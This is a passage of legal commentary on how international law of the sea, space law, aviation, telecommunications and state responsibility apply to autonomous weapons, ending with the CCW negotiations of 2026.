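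The law is less settled in a neutral state's exclusive economic zone, where the coastal state controls natural resources up to 200 nautical miles out. Belligerents may fight there, but the San Remo Manual requires them to have "due regard" for the coastal state's rights and to notify it of any mines they lay. The Newport Manual describes these duties as a proposal for new law. Seta finds that nine states' military manuals, including those of Australia, France and the United Kingdom, recognise the neutral state's rights, but the American manual does not. He concludes that due regard still applies, but less strictly than in peacetime.

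This disagreement affects Crootof's torpedo mine, which might sit beside a neutral state's gas platforms or fishing grounds. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. A reviewer should therefore test both how the mine selects a ship and what the torpedo does after a miss.

### Weapons in orbit and on the moon

Space law leaves states more freedom. Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids them to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space, but it does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. But states may use the moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, and may not build military bases or test any type of weapon there. An autonomous satellite that fires metal pellets could therefore comply with Article IV in orbit, but its owner could not test it on the moon.

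Crootof suggests that a weapon too indiscriminate for use on Earth might be lawful in space, where there are almost no civilians. But space has many civilian satellites, and debris from one destroyed satellite can damage others, so her argument is weaker for crowded orbits.

She also suggests that an autonomous weapon nobody can control might be a weapon of mass destruction, especially if it could attack targets on Earth. The treaty does not define the term, but the usual definition, written by a UN commission in 1948, covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Under that definition, a runaway satellite that could destroy only one aircraft at a time would not qualify, because the test is the scale of destruction, regardless of whether anyone controls the weapon. Autonomy could count only indirectly, for example if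 it allowed a swarm to cause as much destruction as the listed weapons.

To support a wider meaning of "weapons of mass destruction", Crootof cites an American criminal statute that applies the term to ordinary explosive devices, including grenades. But using that definition in Article IV would turn a ban on exceptionally destructive weapons into a ban on most explosive ones. An uncontrollable weapon would more likely be unlawful as an indiscriminate weapon than as a weapon of mass destruction.

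Crootof writes that a state must pay for damage caused by its space weapon, whether the damage was intended or due to a malfunction. This is correct only for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, for which the Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching state liable regardless of fault. In 1978 a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars. But if one state's space object damages another's in space, the launching state is liable only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault.

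The convention does not define fault, which is a serious problem for autonomous weapons. Suppose a software error makes an armed satellite hit another state's satellite. The victim state would have to show something like inadequate testing or an ignored warning, and the launching state would hold most of the evidence.

Whatever the satellite does, the Registration Convention may also apply. It requires its parties to record the objects they launch and give the UN basic information about them. For a nuclear-powered satellite, Crootof also points to a set of non-binding UN principles.

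### Civil aircraft and flight MH17

An autonomous weapon can endanger civil aircraft by flying among them or by mistaking one for a target. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their military aircraft. A later amendment, Article 3 *bis*, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Crootof mentions both duties but not the simpler rule that a military aircraft needs permission to fly over another state's territory, including its territorial sea. That rule affects every armed drone, because the right of innocent passage through the territorial sea applies only to ships.

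Under Article 89, the convention does not affect the freedom of action of belligerent or neutral states in a war, and they need not notify anyone. A state that declares a national emergency has the same freedom, but only after notifying the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency. Crootof merges these two rules when she writes that states must notify the Council before disregarding the convention's protections in wars or emergencies.

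Article 89 removes only duties that come from the Chicago Convention. Under the law of armed conflict, civil aircraft are still civilian objects unless they become military objectives, and the San Remo Manual lists civil airliners among the aircraft exempt from attack. War therefore gives an attacker no general permission to shoot at airliners.

The case over Flight MH17 has since tested how these rules apply in a conflict. A surface-to-air missile destroyed the Malaysia Airlines aircraft over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in 2022. On 12 May 2025, the Government of the Netherlands announced that the Council had found Russia responsible (*ICAO Council*, 2025). ICAO said the claim, made under Article 3 *bis*, was "well founded in fact and in law". This was the Council's first ruling on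 the merits of a dispute between states.

The formal decision came on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Russia contested the ruling "on all grounds", including jurisdiction and the facts, according to AP (2025). The Moscow Times (2025) quoted Russia's argument that the Chicago Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict". The Council can rule only on disputes about that convention, so if it did not apply, the victims' states would need another forum, even though other law protects airliners.

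The case also shows the limits of enforcement. The ruling came almost eleven years after the attack, and Australia and the Netherlands next asked for an order that Russia negotiate with them, as The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17* reported. Still, the wording of Article 3 *bis* doesn't distinguish between an aircraft selected by a person and one selected by a computer, so a state that lets an air-defence system fire by itself should expect the same kind of claim if the system hits an airliner.

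### Radio links and jamming

Most autonomous weapons use radio to report or receive instructions, and some are designed to jam radio signals. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that coordinates radio use, forbids harmful interference with other states' services. Interference is harmful if it endangers radio navigation or other safety services, or if it seriously degrades, blocks or repeatedly interrupts radio communications.

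Article 48 gives military radio a broad exemption. States keep "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, but these must follow measures against harmful interference "so far as possible". Crootof quotes both parts, then concludes that autonomous weapons will probably fall within the exemption except when states use them for non-military purposes. But the exception in Article 48 depends on the type of service. Military equipment must generally follow the ordinary rules when it takes part in public communications or other services that the union regulates. A warship that uses a commercial satellite service may therefore have to follow them even on a purely military mission.

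It is unclear how far the exemption protects deliberate jamming. The phrase "so far as possible" allows for military need, but a navy that jammed a busy port merely for practice could hardly claim the interference was unavoidable.

Aviation law may also apply when jamming affects aircraft. In 2025 the ICAO Council considered repeated interference with satellite navigation from North Korea, which had not replied to the Council's letter within thirty days. The Council decided to report the matter to the ICAO Assembly as an infraction of the Chicago Convention. A state that relies on the telecommunications exemption may therefore still face a complaint about aviation safety.

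### An uncrewed vessel in a foreign territorial sea

Suppose State A sends an armed, uncrewed naval vessel through State B's territorial sea in peacetime. Operators ashore supervise it through a commercial satellite. Twelve kilometres from B's coast, it launches a surveillance drone and jams satellite navigation around a port.

| Event | Rule and source | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
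| The vessel enters B's waters | It has innocent passage if it is a ship (UNCLOS, Articles 17–19) | It is legally only a weapon, or it travels underwater |
| It carries weapons | Carrying them does not by itself end innocent passage (Article 19) | It practises with them or threatens B |
| It launches the drone | Passage is no longer innocent (Article 19) | It launches beyond 12 nautical miles, or as a normal part of transit through a strait |
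| The drone flies over B's waters | A needs B's permission (Chicago Convention, Article 3) | B has agreed, or a right of transit passage applies |
| It jams the port | Passage is no longer innocent (Article 19), and A may have caused harmful interference (telecommunications constitution) | The signal affects only A's own equipment |
| The jamming reaches airliners | A may have breached its duties on aviation safety (Chicago Convention) | No civil aircraft rely on the signal |
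| It uses the satellite link | The ordinary radio rules generally apply (telecommunications constitution, Article 48) | The link is a purely military one |
| The satellite hits another satellite | The launching state pays if it was at fault (Liability Convention) | The damage occurs on Earth, where fault is unnecessary |
| B asks it to comply and it does not | B may order it to leave if it is a warship, and prevent non-innocent passage in any case (UNCLOS, Articles 25 and 30) | It complies with the request |
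| B suffers loss | A is responsible for loss caused by the breach (Article 31) | The loss has another cause |

If A and B were at war, B's territorial sea would be a lawful area of combat, and B could not rely on the rules of innocent passage to keep A's forces out. If A were at war with a third state and B were neutral, A could not use B's waters as a base for attacks, though B could let the vessel pass. If B were notified of a serious violation and failed to stop it within a reasonable time, the third state could use strictly necessary force against an immediate threat.

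State A could avoid several of the peacetime breaches by programming the vessel to lock its drone launcher and jammer within 12 nautical miles of a foreign coast. But the lock would have to work without satellite navigation, because the jammer could prevent the vessel from determining its own position.

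## What to do where existing law gives no answer

Some questions will remain unanswered even after a reviewer has checked every relevant treaty. Crootof's main example is who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it deliberately.

### War crimes that nobody intended

Suppose an army carefully tests an autonomous aircraft and sends it to destroy tanks, but an unforeseen software fault makes it bomb a hospital. In 2007, a semi-autonomous South African gun did malfunction, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14, according to another chapter in the NATO volume.

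The bombing may leave nobody criminally liable. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. But the officer who launched the aircraft expected it to hit tanks, and its programmers did not know about the fault. Commanders can also be liable for failing to stop their subordinates' crimes, but here no subordinate committed one.

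This gap covers fewer cases than it may seem to. An officer who sends a weapon into a crowded town, knowing that it cannot recognise civilians, is at least reckless. National law can also punish negligence. Crootof expects national law to handle many of these cases, because states are responsible for investigating and prosecuting war crimes. The operator, the programmer or the manufacturer might be responsible, depending on the case. She calls sorting this out "a regulatory headache" and suggests that states try different rules at home before adopting the successful ones internationally.

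In a later article, *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposes that states should pay compensation for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. She calls these violations "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the law makes someone compensate the victim, often whether or not anyone meant to cause harm. Crootof compares her proposal to the tort law that developed when industrial machines began to injure people. Criminal law would continue to deal with deliberate crimes.

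### When a state answers for its weapons

The law of state responsibility already provides part of an answer. Its rules are mostly customary, and the UN's International Law Commission set them out in a series of articles in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then end the breach and make reparation.

Crootof concludes that states will probably be responsible for wrongful acts involving their autonomous weapons and will owe compensation to injured states. But she adds that a sufficiently autonomous machine might come to resemble a private actor, in which case the state might not be directly responsible for its actions.

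Roberta Arnold, a member of the NATO-led project's legal study group, takes a different view in the preceding chapter of the same book. She argues that the state is responsible for what the weapon does, however independently it behaves, because people acting for the state program it and decide to deploy it. In wartime, Additional Protocol I also makes a party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

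Arnold thinks this holds even if a weapon "disobeys" its instructions, because Article 7 of the 2001 articles covers state bodies and officials that exceed their authority. That argument is weaker, since a weapon is neither a state body nor an official. But she doesn't need it, because the decision to deploy the weapon is enough.

Crootof's comparison with private actors is also flawed, because private actors have their own legal duties and can pay damages or go to prison. A weapon can do neither, so releasing the state could leave nobody responsible. States have since agreed with Arnold on this point. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records their conclusion that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts involving these weapons. The group's December 2025 draft adds that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states,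 parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

It is harder to show that the state broke a rule. Proportionality, for example, depends on what the commander reasonably expected. If careful testing could not have revealed the fault in the aircraft, the state could argue that bombing the hospital was an accident and not a breach. Crootof's 2016 proposal would not apply if that argument succeeded, because it covers only violations. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts.

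A state might also plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance materially impossible. The usual example is a storm that blows a military aircraft across a border. Arnold notes that a state cannot use this defence if its own negligence or recklessness caused the harm, so poor testing would defeat it. She adds that a state with a valid defence may still be expected to compensate for the loss, but Article 27 leaves that question open. She therefore welcomes agreements between states on compensation, especially since the exact cause of a malfunction may be hard to find.

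Such agreements could also be useful before a weapon is deployed. Some lawyers doubt that a state can validly consent to another state's use of an autonomous weapon on its territory unless it understands how the weapon works. Arnold argues that the two states should agree in advance on the permitted mission and on who is responsible if it fails.

### Why victims may still get nothing

Arnold concludes that the existing rules on state responsibility are adequate and that autonomous weapons need no special treaty on this subject. She thinks the practical problem is access to a remedy. Only a state can bring a claim under the law of state responsibility, and an injured family's government may not want to. The family must instead rely on human rights law, criminal proceedings or a civil suit.

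A civil suit in the family's own country usually fails because of state immunity, the customary rule that one state's courts generally may not hear cases against another state. Crootof expects the rule to protect a state whose autonomous weapon is involved in a human rights abuse abroad. In 2012, the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing victims of Nazi war crimes to sue Germany in Italian courts, even though the crimes were grave and some had taken place in Italy. Germany remained legally responsible for the crimes, but the victims could not sue it in Italian courts.

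Arnold notes that these obstacles exist whatever weapon a state uses. That is true of immunity, but the evidence about an autonomous weapon, like that about an armed satellite, may be in software records that only the state holds. War torts alone would not solve this, because victims would also need a court or claims commission that could hear them. A state that wants to honor its promises of accountability could keep those records and set up a compensation procedure before it deploys the weapon.

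### Codes of conduct or a treaty

Where treaties and custom give no clear answer, Crootof recommends soft law, meaning non-binding texts and understandings that influence what states regard as proper. Soft law can later become binding. The UN General Assembly's Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not a treaty, but several of its provisions, including the bans on slavery and torture, are now customary law. When the European Parliament called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2014, however, Crootof doubted that the call would make much practical difference, partly because some member states' forces already had such weapons.

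Crootof was most enthusiastic about codes of conduct, which technical experts usually draft for a specific problem and can revise easily. She gave the example of guidelines on self-replicating nanotechnology that their publisher had updated six times. Because nobody yet fully understood the benefits and risks of autonomous weapons, she thought flexible codes might be better than negotiating a treaty.

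That was a reasonable argument in 2015, but a government can abandon a code as easily as it can revise one. REAIM, a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI, is an example of how support can fade. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the declaration from the 2024 summit in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that this third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026.

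The speed at which autonomous weapons are developing is another argument for binding rules. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for binding restrictions and warned of a widening "gap between technological capability and regulatory constraint", as Common Dreams reported. Crootof saw uncertainty about how the technology would develop as a reason to wait. But a treaty can be flexible. States amended the CCW's protocol on mines in 1996, though that was 16 years after they adopted it. A treaty could also set the main prohibitions and leave technical standards to codes that experts can update.

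### American and British policy

Crootof also advises states to publish their national policies, so that others can criticise or copy them. One of her two examples is the US directive of 2012. She writes that it had received little criticism and that scholars had widely adopted its definitions. The directive required training so that operators could use "appropriate levels of human judgment" and understand what the weapon could and could not do.

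The British doctrine note of 2011 reserved "autonomous" for machines with a human level of situational understanding. Critics objected that this definition was so demanding that the policy would apply to almost nothing. The Harpy, which attacks radars without any information about the wider battle, would not have counted as autonomous.

The US Defense Department replaced its directive in January 2023 but kept the standard of appropriate human judgment. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to Tan's (2026) report for China's Xinhua news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. By late September the government had not published a new version.

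Britain's Ministry of Defence replaced its note in 2017 with a doctrine publication that kept the demanding definition. The ministry's AI policy of June 2022 instead opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle, so it is relevant to simple weapons as well as sophisticated ones.

The American directive supports Crootof's view that a published policy can spread. Its test of whether a weapon can "select and engage" targets became part of the description that states agreed on in 2026. But the US government could remove the directive's safeguards on its own.

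### The CCW talks and the report of September 2026

Crootof also hoped that regular meetings would produce shared norms and reveal where the law was unclear. Her example was the first CCW experts' meeting, in May 2014, which brought together more than 80 states, UN agencies and campaigners. Delegates said it helped them form common understandings. A formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019, including one that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

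From 2024 the experts worked on elements of a possible instrument. One argument in their final week, in September 2026, was over which law applies to autonomous weapons, the subject of Crootof's chapter. The Chair's draft required states to use these weapons only in accordance with "applicable international law", in particular the law of armed conflict. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records three main options.

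| Wording | Who favoured it | Effect on other areas of law |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable international law, in particular the law of armed conflict | Panama, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Norway and others | Includes any that apply |
| Rules of international law applicable in armed conflict | Proposed by the United States; Canada supported it, and Britain and Israel could accept it | Includes any that apply during a conflict |
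| Applicable law of armed conflict | Israel's first choice | Leaves them out |

Panama argued that other law, including human rights law and custom, applied in war alongside the law of armed conflict. Bangladesh added international criminal law, the law of state responsibility and the law on when states may use force. Pakistan pointed out that some obligations arise before anyone plans an attack. Israel replied that the wider wording could bring obligations from other areas of law into a paragraph about armed conflict. Norway thought this fear was exaggerated because the word "applicable" already excluded irrelevant rules.

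The final report adopted the narrow wording, which refers only to the law of armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). This goes against the position Crootof took in 2015, but states are still bound by their other treaties. A weapons review under Article 36, for example, must still take all of them into account.

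The delegates also disagreed about control. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond. Norway answered that the proposal didn't require constant supervision, but that someone had to be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon if the law required one because circumstances had changed. The ICRC similarly held that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack but need not always control the weapon directly.

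According to the final report, complying with the law requires human judgement and control. But Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States weakened other parts of the text. The experts removed references to ethics and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Traceability matters for Arnold's problem of remedies, because victims may depend on records of what the weapon did and who authorised it. Tan, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, adds that the cuts included a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The two countries brought about ten lawyers each to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

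The report may also do little to help create customary law. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the report was adopted that the text created no new obligations and that accepting it did not mean acknowledging settled custom. A statement like this limits the report's value as evidence of what states accept as law. A reviewer can still use the report as a list of points on which no state was prepared to block agreement.

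### The Review Conference of November 2026

By the end of the September session, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. The same article describes a plan by Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, for a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years.

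The decision was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. They and their allies argued that the existing law of war was not written for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST, a legal news service. This figure is not comparable with the 76 states in September, which covered a narrower category.

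The United States preferred non-binding norms. It has long argued that commanders need flexibility to decide how much human judgement a situation requires, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. Russia maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. The CCW works by consensus, so either country alone could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

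The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the majority's concessions. Its proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts of this wording. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

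The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide whether it should be a binding protocol only after the drafting. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty, and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

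Twelve years of talks have partly fulfilled Crootof's hopes. States now share a description of the weapons and agree that people and governments remain accountable. They also know much more precisely where they disagree. But the talks did not persuade the states that opposed binding rules, and the consensus procedure gave those states little reason to compromise.

Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated both treaties that way. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, but neither country joined those earlier treaties, and neither would have to join a new one.
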